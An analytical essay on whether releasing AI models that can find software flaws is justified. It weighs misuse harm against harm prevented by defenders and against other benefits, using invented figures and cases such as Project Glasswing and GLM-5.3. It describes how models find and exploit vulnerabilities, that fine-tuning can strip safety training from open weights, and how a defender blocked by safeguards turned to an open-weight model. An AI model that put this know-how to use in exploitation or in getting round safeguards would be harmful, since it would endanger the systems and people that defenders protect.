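# Defensive hardening and offsetting benefits in arguments for releasing AI models

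## Two claims made for releasing a powerful AI model

When a company releases a powerful AI model, it often claims in its launch post that the model helps defenders. Defenders are the people and organizations that protect computer systems, such as security teams, the volunteers and firms that maintain widely used software, and hospitals and utilities that need to keep their networks running. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI said it aimed for its models to "bring significant advantages for defenders, who are often outnumbered and under-resourced".

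The sentence can mean that defenders who have the model will stop attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the release does less harm than it seems to, or even lowers harm overall. It can also mean that the model is useful enough, to defenders among others, to justify some harm. The first claim is a prediction about how many attacks succeed. Someone who makes the second can expect more successful attacks and still favour the release.

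### What a release is

An AI model is in practice a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that runs them. A release is any step that gives people outside the developer access to the model, whether they are a few vetted partners or the whole public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Three forms of release are enough for weighing misuse against defence, because what matters most is who can use the model and what the developer can still do once somebody misuses it.

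A restricted release admits only vetted users, such as security teams, on the developer's conditions. In Project Glasswing, for example, the developer Anthropic gave a model to twelve launch partners and over 40 other organisations, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. A general release admits any customer, but only through the developer's own service. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic has used both forms for a single model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users get the model as Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply to use it as Mythos.

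An open-weight release puts a model's parameters online for download, and nobody can undo it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already have, and by default does not see what they do with them. Hosting sites can also take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a real barrier to casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a motivated misuser who kept a copy.

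One model can pass through all three forms quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company's explanation was that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a release in three stages, with access first for vetted security partners, then more broadly through Z.ai's service, and finally through the weights. The weights went online on 28 August. "The release of GLM-5.3" therefore covers three decisions taken within two weeks, and an argument that justified giving the partners access did not automatically justify publishing the weights.

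### Why a flaw-finding model serves both sides

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend, such as skip a password check. Attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities the same way. A person or a model reads the code, guesses where one of the programmer's assumptions might fail, and tests the guess with an input designed to break it. The defender then writes a correction (a patch), releases it and waits for users to install it, while the attacker writes code that uses the vulnerability (an exploit) and picks a target.

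So a model that is better at the shared part helps whoever is asking, and the developer often cannot tell who that is. A request to check a program for weaknesses looks the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a filter strict enough to block attackers can also hamper defenders. Both defenders and attackers have already used models to find flaws. The Next Web, a technology news site, described how Anthropic's model found more than 10,000 serious flaws for defenders, and how a criminal used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor authentication, build an exploit and use it before any defender knew of the flaw.

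The balance between the two uses can still differ from model to model. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks, although its score on one such test, ExploitBench, was 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them probably favors defenders more than one that is good at both, since a maintainer can often patch a flaw without a working attack, though a skilled attacker can still write the attack by hand.

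### The quantities and the claims

Stating the claims exactly requires three quantities. Each compares the world with the release to the same world without it, and is an expected value, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

- M, the added misuse harm, is the expected extra harm from people misusing the released model, before defensive use is counted.
- D, the prevented harm, is the expected harm that defenders avert because they have the released model.
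- B, the other benefits, is everything good that the release brings apart from prevented harm: faster programming, medical research, cheaper services, and so on.

Subtracting D from M gives the residual harm, M − D. If it is negative, the release lowers harm overall.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made almost the same distinction for a related question, whether publishing AI research that people could misuse makes misuse worse. They compared how much publication helps attackers (M) with how much it helps defenders (D). They deliberately left economic growth and scientific progress out of that comparison, but added that these general benefits (B) might outweigh the harm even where publication helps attackers more. That is a separate argument, which their framework is not built to test.

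With these letters, the two meanings of "this model helps defenders" become three inequalities, because the claim about prevented harm comes in two strengths.

| Claim | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hardening claim | D > 0 | Defensive use averts some harm |
| Strong hardening claim | D > M | Defensive use averts more harm than misuse adds |
| Offset claim | B > M − D | The other benefits exceed the harm that remains |

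Hardening here means making possible targets harder to attack or quicker to recover. The standard example is finding and patching flaws. The weak hardening claim is easy to establish, because it holds if the model helps a defender patch even one flaw that an attacker would otherwise have used and that the defender would not have found without the model. Little follows from the claim, since it can be true whatever the size of M.

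One of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a developer is considering a general release of a flaw-finding model and knows that M = 100, D = 40 and B = 50, all in a common unit. The weak hardening claim holds because defenders avert 40 units of harm. The strong one fails because 60 units remain, and the offset claim fails because the benefit of 50 is less than that remaining harm. The release would leave the world 10 units worse off, even though the patches and the benefits to customers were real.

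A developer can easily count help to defenders twice, because defensive use does look like a benefit. Subtracting the 40 already accounts for that help. A developer who also lists it among the model's benefits will compare 40 + 50 = 90 with the remaining 60 and mistakenly approve the release. Tse and colleagues list defensive use under the benefits of open weights, beside privacy and better service for neglected languages, and bring it up again when they discuss how well a society can absorb harm. They add nothing up, so this causes no error. In a sum, an averted attack belongs only in D. If a security team gets the same protection at lower cost, no harm has been averted, and the saving belongs in B.

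Using a single unit is a large simplification. It requires an exchange rate between stolen savings, interrupted hospital care and cheaper software. It also hides the difference between likely small harms and unlikely large ones. Near-certain petty fraud that does 100 units of harm gives the same M as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that does 10,000. Some people would accept the fraud for a large enough B but would refuse the chance of disaster however large B was. They want a risk limit, a level of residual risk above which nobody may release the model.

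### Safeguards and marginal risk

Along with the point about defenders, launch posts tend to include claims that the model's safeguards stop misuse and that similar models already exist. Both can be good arguments, but neither is a hardening claim or an offset claim.

A safeguard is a measure on the model or its service that stops or detects misuse. OpenAI describes training its models to refuse clearly abusive requests, monitoring that can block an answer or pass the request to a weaker model, and outside testers who try to break these safeguards. Such measures affect M, and the example's figure of 100 already assumes whatever safeguards the model has. If better ones cut M to 50, the residual harm falls to 10 and the offset claim now holds, with B still at 50. But defenders avert no more harm than before, and the strong hardening claim still fails. Safeguards can also block defensive work.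 OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse in cybersecurity "without severely impacting defensive uses". A filter that halved M but also blocked half of the defensive work would leave 30 units of harm, compared with 10 if it blocked none of that work.

How much safeguards reduce M depends on how the model is released. On the developer's own service, several layers of safeguards work together. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are public, only the model's safety training still applies, and training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. They conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do after modifying it. An estimate of M for a general release on the developer's service is therefore a poor guide to M for the same model released as a download.

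The argument from similar models concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea for open models, measuring added risk against closed models and older technology such as web search. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, one more source adds little risk. This reasoning is sound, and the definition of M as *extra* harm already allows for it, but its conclusions go out of date quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, based on models far weaker than GLM-5.3.

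People who use the argument often apply it only to attackers. If attackers have a substitute, defenders may well have it too, and Shevlane and Dafoe insist on asking what each side would have obtained anyway. Suppose existing models already supply nine-tenths of everything in the example. Then M = 10, D = 4 and B = 5, the residual harm is 6, and the three verdicts stay the same, with a tenth as much at stake. The argument favours the release only where access to substitutes is uneven, for instance where criminals already have a comparable model and most defenders do not. Anyone who claims that access is uneven in this way needs separate evidence for it.

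There is also disagreement about the right baseline for judging a release. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. To avoid this, Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the arguments that somebody else will soon publish the same thing and that one more publication adds little, and ask what decision they want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable rule for a field, but a single developer whose rival published an equivalent model last week may fairly reply that holding back now protects nobody.

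### What turns on the difference

The weak hardening claim and the offset claim can each be true without the other. In the example, defenders avert real harm, but the other benefits do not offset the rest. If D were 0 and B were 150, the model would not help defenders, but its benefits would comfortably exceed the harm. The strong hardening claim, however, implies the offset claim whenever B is above zero. If D is greater than M, no residual harm is left to offset, so a developer who could show this would have little need to mention the other benefits.

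The claims also support different decisions, and this difference matters most in practice. Prevented harm depends on what defenders do with the model, and the defenders who matter most may be few. Suppose that most of the 40 units in the example come from several hundred security teams and software maintainers. Releasing the model only to them could keep most of D while adding only a small part of M. The strong hardening claim, which is false for a general release, might then be true. A convincing argument about defenders can therefore support giving the model to them first, or only to them, but releasing it to everyone else requires further justification.

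The other benefits mostly favour wider access, since a model that only a few hundred organisations may use for security work doesn't help a schoolteacher or a small business. Some require the weights themselves, and Tse and colleagues mention offline use on sensitive data and research that involves looking inside the model. They also mention defenders who want to adapt a model and run it on their own machines, so an open-weight release can raise D as well as B. In their view, whether such a release lowers the net risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them.

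The appropriate response to bad news depends on which quantity it concerns. If defenders don't install patches, D is smaller than the developer thought, and the developer may need to give them a longer head start or more help with installation. If the model saves businesses less money than expected, B is smaller, but the hardening claim is unaffected. In a restricted or general release, the developer can respond to either problem by narrowing access or withdrawing the model. A developer who learns after publishing the weights that D was 10 rather than 40 can still help defenders catch up but cannot withdraw the model.

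## The view that defensive use lowers the harm a release causes

People who hold this view point out that the flaws a model finds in old programs already exist, and that any criminal or intelligence service that notices one can use it until somebody repairs it. Defenders have lacked enough skilled people to look for these flaws. If a model makes the search easy, the argument goes, defenders should gain more in the end because they can repair what they find, and a lasting repair stops attacks that depend on the flaw.

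Security researchers at Anthropic make the historical version of this argument in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. When fuzzers first appeared, some people feared they would help attackers find flaws. They did help attackers, but fuzzing has since become a routine part of defence. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course, with defenders eventually fixing most bugs before new code ships. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

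*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar forecast based on the shift from sparse to dense searching. As an invented example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them independently, and the defender patches every find at once. If each finds 1%, the attacker has ten flaws, and nearly all of them still work. If each finds half, the attacker has 500, of which 250 still work. The number of working flaws falls back to about ten only when each finds 99%, and it reaches zero if both find everything. Equal improvement on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The post predicts a rough 2026 and 2027 partly because patches roll out slowly. It is optimistic only about finding flaws, and argues that building exploits favours attackers, with one exception.

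### From access to fewer break-ins

For defensive use to avert harm, defenders must get access to the model, use it to find flaws, confirm them, write fixes and get the fixes installed, and attackers must then have less to exploit. Losses at each step compound, so if four-fifths of the possible benefit survives each of the six steps, only about a quarter remains at the end.

Defenders can't use AI tools if they can't pay for them, don't qualify for access or lack the staff to run them. They can also lose access they already have. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national cyber security, warns that countries' defence now depends on access that others can revoke. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens for a time in 2026, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article about a rival model. Hospitals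 and utilities, unlike attackers, also need to check that an AI tool is reliable enough for critical work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says no standard method exists for doing so.

Finding flaws has become the cheap part of hardening software. Carlini and colleagues put each program in an isolated environment, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and experiment. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, and separate copies then searched the files, starting with the highest-rated. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any affected machine, and produced several dozen other findings. Many volunteer projects could not afford that sum, though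 it would be a minor expense for a bank.

Someone then has to check which reports are real. Anthropic had another copy of the model review each one, and paid human specialists to check the most serious before sending them to maintainers. The specialists agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, so the reports were mostly good. But a backlog built up, and when Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

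A working exploit is the quickest way to confirm that a flaw matters, and it saves maintainers a lot of argument about which flaws to fix first. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos Preview, found that earlier models would describe an interesting bug and then stop, leaving open whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. But a working exploit is also what attackers most want, so a model that helps defenders more is likely to add most to M, the added misuse harm, at the step where it confirms that a flaw can be exploited.

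Fixing a flaw takes longer than writing a few lines of code, because defenders have to test that the patch won't take down the system it is supposed to protect. Attackers only need an exploit that works. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders mathematically and varies how well AI performs each task. In the model, the speed of writing and testing patches affected the success of attacks more than the speed of finding flaws or building exploits did.

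Installing patches is probably the weakest step in defence. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that organisations have long taken weeks to months to install patches, and that some old systems have no patches available. Publishing a patch can leave slow users worse off, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the maintainer changed. Models have become much better at turning known flaws into attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested models on flaws that Firefox's maker had fixed in version 148 but that remained in version 147. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

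An installed patch prevents harm only if someone would have exploited the flaw. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities. The number of patched flaws is therefore a poor measure of D, the prevented harm, unless defenders can tell which flaws attackers would exploit. If exploits become easier to produce, that percentage may rise, and each patch would then prevent more harm on average, while each unpatched machine would be more dangerous. Attackers can also switch to methods that software patches don't stop, such as using stolen passwords or deceiving people over the phone.

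### Two restricted releases in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company believed the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected others, including some less careful developers, to build comparable models before long. It thought defenders most needed time before that happened, so it gave early access to companies and foundations whose software nearly everyone else runs, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

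That choice of partners matters to the argument because one fix to a major operating system can protect millions of people who never use the AI model. A small group may therefore account for a large part of D. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which helps with the cost of finding and fixing flaws.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in May that the ability to build exploits was a main reason for holding back Mythos Preview. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A developer could cite that gap to defend the general release of such a model, but with Mythos Preview the gap had largely closed. Anthropic said that wider access to models of this class would need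 safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less capable model.

OpenAI's restricted release came a week later, with somewhat different reasoning. Its general model, GPT-5.4, was already widely available, and OpenAI considered the existing safeguards good enough for that. It had trained a variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to refuse less and do more, including analysing compiled software without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model. It would therefore offer the more permissive variant first to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, while opening its wider access scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

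OpenAI also said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use automated identity checks and objective criteria to decide who gets access. Anthropic had chosen partners by the importance of their software, which provides more protection per grant of access, while OpenAI's scheme can reach competent defenders the company doesn't know. Neither method detects intent. A verified employee can still misuse a model or lose control of an account, and Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. M under restricted release is presumably small but not zero.

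OpenAI later split access to a single model in the same way. In September 2026 it said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### How much a head start buys

How much protection defenders get from early access depends on how fast they close flaws and how long they have. The following model uses invented numbers. Suppose that defenders never patch 20% of the flaws and patch the other 80% at a steady proportional rate, with a time constant of 10 weeks, meaning that about 37% of the patchable flaws remain open after each 10 weeks. The share of all flaws still open after t weeks is then

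0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/10)

That gives about 49% after 10 weeks and 31% after 20. Half of all the flaws are closed in the first 10 weeks, another 19% in the next 10, and only 7% in the 10 after that. The table also shows how the result changes if one assumption does.

| Head start | Basic case | Patching starts 5 weeks late | Time constant of 5 weeks | Only 10% never patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 49% | 69% | 31% | 43% |
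| 20 weeks | 31% | 38% | 21% | 22% |
| 30 weeks | 24% | 27% | 20% | 14% |

If the head start is short, faster patching helps most. After 30 weeks, nearly all the remaining exposure comes from systems that nobody patches, and more time with the AI model does little to protect them. The late start is probably the most realistic variation. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw, which is nearly all of a 10-week time constant, even without the time needed to find and confirm the flaw.

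The share of open flaws also understates what an attacker can do, since a single open flaw may be enough to get in. If an organisation has ten serious flaws and each has a 31% chance of being open after 20 weeks, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is open is over 97%. Real flaws are not independent, because well-run organisations patch nearly everything and badly run ones patch nearly nothing. A head start therefore probably makes well-run organisations much safer but does little for badly run ones.

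Defenders had just over 20 weeks between the Glasswing announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Anthropic's newer models at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. On other measures the lead was shorter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the observation that GPT-5.5, a generally available model, equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that by late August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

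In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders' losses depend more on their lead over attackers than on how capable the AI is. A developer decides how many weeks defenders have a new AI before attackers do, and the two sides race to patch or exploit the same flaws. When both sides always had the same AI, moving them from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but hardly changed defenders' losses, which went from 13.8 to 13.2 in the model's own units. Giving defenders Mythos Preview while attackers had only Opus 4.6 cut the losses to 9.5. Withholding the new AI from everyone gives defenders no such lead, so on this account a restricted release is better than either secrecy or general release.

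Their best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, but that figure depends heavily on their assumptions. It falls to 12 weeks if the race involves one flaw instead of two. The success rates came from GPT-5.1 playing five kinds of security expert, and the researchers chose the cost of delay themselves. They also assumed that attackers wait for the developer to publish. Counted from 7 April, the 24 weeks would have ended on 22 September, more than three weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

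Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a defender-first period gives an exclusive head start only to defenders who deploy protection before public release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deployment takes 10 weeks on average, adversaries need an average of 20 weeks to find a substitute, and public release comes after 20 weeks. If deployment and the search for a substitute each have a constant chance of finishing in any given week, however long they have already taken, as Commey assumes, a defender has a 63% chance of deploying in time. Postponing public release forever raises that only to 67%, because adversaries may still find a substitute first. Cutting average deployment time to 5 weeks, with release still at 20 weeks, raises it to 79%. In this example, a developer would do better to spend money on speeding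 up deployment than to delay release further.

### The case for reaching more defenders

Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in computer security, argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that restriction gets the balance wrong. He says defenders were losing long before these models arrived. Testers hired to break into companies succeed alarmingly often, and security teams have time for only the most obvious risks. He thinks frontier models could change this by giving each human engineer perhaps a hundred agents to find bugs, spot badly configured systems and help fix them.

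Saxe doubts that a vetted group alone can build the tools needed to make those agents dependable. The people needed include ordinary engineers in thousands of security departments, open-source enthusiasts, hackers who meet at conferences, and graduate students of the kind who did early work on fuzzing. An access scheme is likely to miss many of them. The companies named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly large banks and established technology and security firms, although OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits with smaller teams in mind. Anthropic has since widened its own scheme, letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access from October 2026.

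Saxe's second argument is about M. Attackers can generally break in when they want to, so a bigger supply of unknown flaws helps them little. If they had been short of such flaws, AI should already have produced a visible surge in successful attacks, and Saxe sees none. The argument is serious, but it also implies a smaller D. If unknown flaws were never what limited attackers, patching them won't stop many attacks either. Saxe's case therefore has to depend on other work agents could do, such as correcting configurations and closing exposed systems, and he admits that this will take enormous innovation. The lack of a visible surge so far is also weak evidence about models that criminals have not yet had.

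Commey's model makes the worry about small defenders more precise. Restriction delays only those who can't get a substitute, and sophisticated adversaries may be better than ordinary defenders at getting one, through theft or a foreign release. Commey's baseline assumes that these adversaries need about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After one year of restriction, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack the capability, so an immediate release would have helped a larger share of the defenders. But opportunistic attackers with no other source would gain most of all, and Commey says the result does not by itself make release preferable.

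Defenders can use open-weight models when access schemes exclude them or other models refuse their requests. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sought AI help investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models. The safeguards on US frontier models blocked the request, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Investigating an attack looks much like preparing one because both involve handling malicious code. A defender who runs the model locally can adapt it to the job and doesn't need the developer's permission during an emergency.

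Z.ai used this argument for GLM-5.3. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and published a list of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai at first gave the sensitive exploit features only to vetted security partners, and spent the two weeks before publishing the weights on safety testing with them.

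Two weeks is very little time for patching. In the head-start model above, about 85% of the flaws would still be open. The share may be lower for widely used software because some defenders had been using comparable closed models since April, but that would not be a result of Z.ai's delay. The delay did give the company a chance to test safeguards, though these are much less effective once people can download and modify the model.

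### What the claim supports when the options compete

Most of these arguments are about which release to choose. The next table continues the earlier example, in which a general release had D = 40 and M = 100. All the figures are invented. Each row shows the change compared with leaving the model unused.

| Option | Prevented harm (D) | Added misuse harm (M) | Residual harm (M − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
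| Developer shares only patches and warnings | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Restricted release | 30 | 5 | −25 |
| General release | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Open-weight release | 50 | 150 | 100 |

A developer who cites all 40 units of prevented harm to justify general release is counting 30 that a restricted release would also have prevented. General release prevents only 10 more units of harm, and it adds 95 units from misuse. To support general release, the hardening argument has to show that the added protection outweighs the added misuse. That requires evidence about defenders who get access only when the model becomes generally available. Evidence about what large, vetted partners achieved can't show this, because they would have access under a restricted release too.

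Saxe would reject the numbers in the third row. If small defenders and independent tool-builders raise D to 130, and attackers gain so little that M is 20, general release is clearly the best of the first three options. The two sides disagree about how much useful defence happens outside the vetted group and how many attackers are waiting for this capability, and neither has measured either quantity well.

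A developer can also move down the table over time. If vetted defenders are still fixing important flaws quickly and attackers have no substitute for the model, the hardening claim supports delaying general release. The case for delay weakens once patching stalls or a comparable model becomes available, and it weakens sooner if many capable defenders are still waiting for access.

Some protection can spread without wider access to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest part, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. For a hospital that needs a patch, this arrangement works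 almost as well as direct access, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to invent a new kind of defensive tool.

In one case from cryptography, most defenders need no access to the AI models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program will not remove them. But replacements already exist. The US post-quantum standards use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers, so defenders only have to switch to them, though this is slow. Both companies moved their own deadlines for switching from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcements, eight large technology companies had backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint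 statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The two developers told the US government about their findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods, explaining that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". A bank can install the new standards without knowing how the attack works, so publishing the method now would increase M but add little to D. In July, Anthropic had instead published its attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) noted that neither attack affected any system in use, so waiting would have protected nobody, and other cryptographers could learn from the results.

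Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Outside cryptographers can't check the December findings or look for related weaknesses, and organisations must decide how urgently to spend money on the switch without knowing which of their systems are exposed. The two companies also acknowledge that withholding the method doesn't stop someone else from discovering it. If that happens before the switch is complete, systems still using the old cryptography will be open to attack, and messages that someone has already recorded will stay exposed even after the switch.

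## The view that a model's benefits can justify accepting some harm

A developer can admit that a general release will help attackers more than defenders and still think the release is right. People also use the model to write software, study diseases and run small businesses, and these uses have value even if they never stop an attack. The offset claim is that these other benefits (B) outweigh the residual harm (M − D).

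Most people already reason this way about useful technologies. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet few people want to ban cars. The telephone is a closer comparison to AI models because much of its harm comes from deliberate misuse. Phone companies try to block scam calls, but nobody asks them to show that telephones prevent more fraud than they enable. Telephones might well fail that test, but it wouldn't matter much because their other uses justify having them.

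A rule that ignored a model's wider benefits (B) could allow its release only if the help it gave defenders (D) were at least as large as the harm from its misuse (M). Suppose a translation model helps a few fraudsters write to victims in foreign languages (M = 1), does nothing for defenders (D = 0) and is useful to millions of travellers and migrants (B = 1,000). The rule would forbid its release. A looser rule might permit up to 5 units of harm, but its supporters would need a reason to accept that harm, and the obvious one is that the technology is useful. They would then have to explain why usefulness can justify 5 units but never 6. Supporters of fixed limits have answers, though these work better for catastrophes than for fraud.

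### What withholding a model costs

Withholding a model also harms people, although they are hard to identify. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) describes a team in Burkina Faso that worked with the International Rescue Committee and used the company's Claude models to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that over 6,000 women attended prenatal appointments but a health worker was present at only 1,762 deliveries, and the team is now trying to find out why. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to prepare its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. If no developer had released a model that could do this work, some patients might have been worse off without anyone knowing.

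Harm caused by releasing a model is often easier to see than harm caused by delaying it, which can bias release decisions towards caution. If a criminal uses a new model to shut down a hospital, journalists will probably name the model and its developer. They are unlikely to write about a clinic that missed a rise in pneumonia because the model it needed was still in testing. Economists have long made a similar complaint about drug regulation, where the public blames regulators for approving harmful drugs but seldom for approving good drugs late.

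The benefit lost to a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. The team in Burkina Faso already had a model that could build dashboards, and delaying the next model would not have taken the dashboards away. B is therefore the gain from the new model over the models people already have. If that gain is worth 50 units a year, a six-month delay loses 25 units, or less if the people who need the model most get early access. Stories about what earlier models achieved are good evidence that AI is useful but weak evidence of how much benefit would be lost by delaying the next model. Anthropic's foreword also mentions more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude, but any attacks those discoveries averted count towards D, not B.

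Anthropic recently chose to delay some of the benefits of its new models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive still opposes a halt to development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Someone who takes the benefits seriously can therefore still favour delaying a release if the delay makes it sufficiently safer.

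Amodei also thinks developers can make AI's risks much smaller, though never zero, by how they train, test and safeguard their models. He objects that people who ask whether the benefits are worth the risks often treat the risk as fixed. This is a useful correction to the offset claim, because a release can satisfy that claim and still do a lot of needless harm. Suppose a developer can release a model without a filter, with M = 100, D = 40 and B = 90. The residual harm is 60, so the benefits exceed it by 30. A filter would halve M and reduce B by 10, so the residual harm would fall to 10 and the surplus would rise to 70. Both versions satisfy the offset claim, but releasing the first would impose 50 extra units of harm for 10 extra units of benefit.

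### The comparison with drug approval

For decades, drug regulators have accepted some harm for the sake of a benefit. They ask what would make a drug safer, such as a lower dose, a clearer warning or regular blood tests. They ask separately whether the drug's benefits outweigh the harm that remains with those measures in place.

In an invented example, 10,000 patients take a new heart drug. The drug prevents 80 deaths, but without precautions it would also cause 20 deaths from liver failure. Monthly blood tests prevent 15 of those 20, leaving 5. The regulator compares the 80 deaths the drug prevents with the 5 it still causes, and does not count the 15 again as a benefit. For an AI model, safeguards and defensive use correspond to the blood tests, and B corresponds to the 80 deaths prevented.

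Drug approval also shows why the acceptable amount of harm depends on the benefit. Some chemotherapy drugs kill a small share of the patients who take them, and regulators approve them because untreated cancer kills far more. No regulator would approve a headache pill with the same death rate. A single limit on harm for all drugs would either keep chemotherapy from cancer patients or allow the headache pill.

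Regulators can also attach conditions to a drug's approval. In the United States, pharmacies may dispense isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, only under a safety programme, and patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests. The drug's benefits can justify its risks under those conditions even if they would not without them. An AI developer makes a similar distinction when it approves a restricted release of a model but refuses a general one.

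The comparison is weakest on who bears the harm. Each patient in the heart-drug example has a 0.8% chance that the drug saves their life and a 0.05% chance that it kills them, and can refuse to take it. If the 5 deaths instead occurred among the patients' neighbours, who never took the drug, the totals would be the same, but the neighbours would bear a risk that they did not choose and that brings them no benefit. Victims of AI misuse are often in the neighbours' position. A pensioner who loses savings to a fraudster may never have used an AI model, and would struggle to find out which one the fraudster used, let alone claim compensation from its developer.

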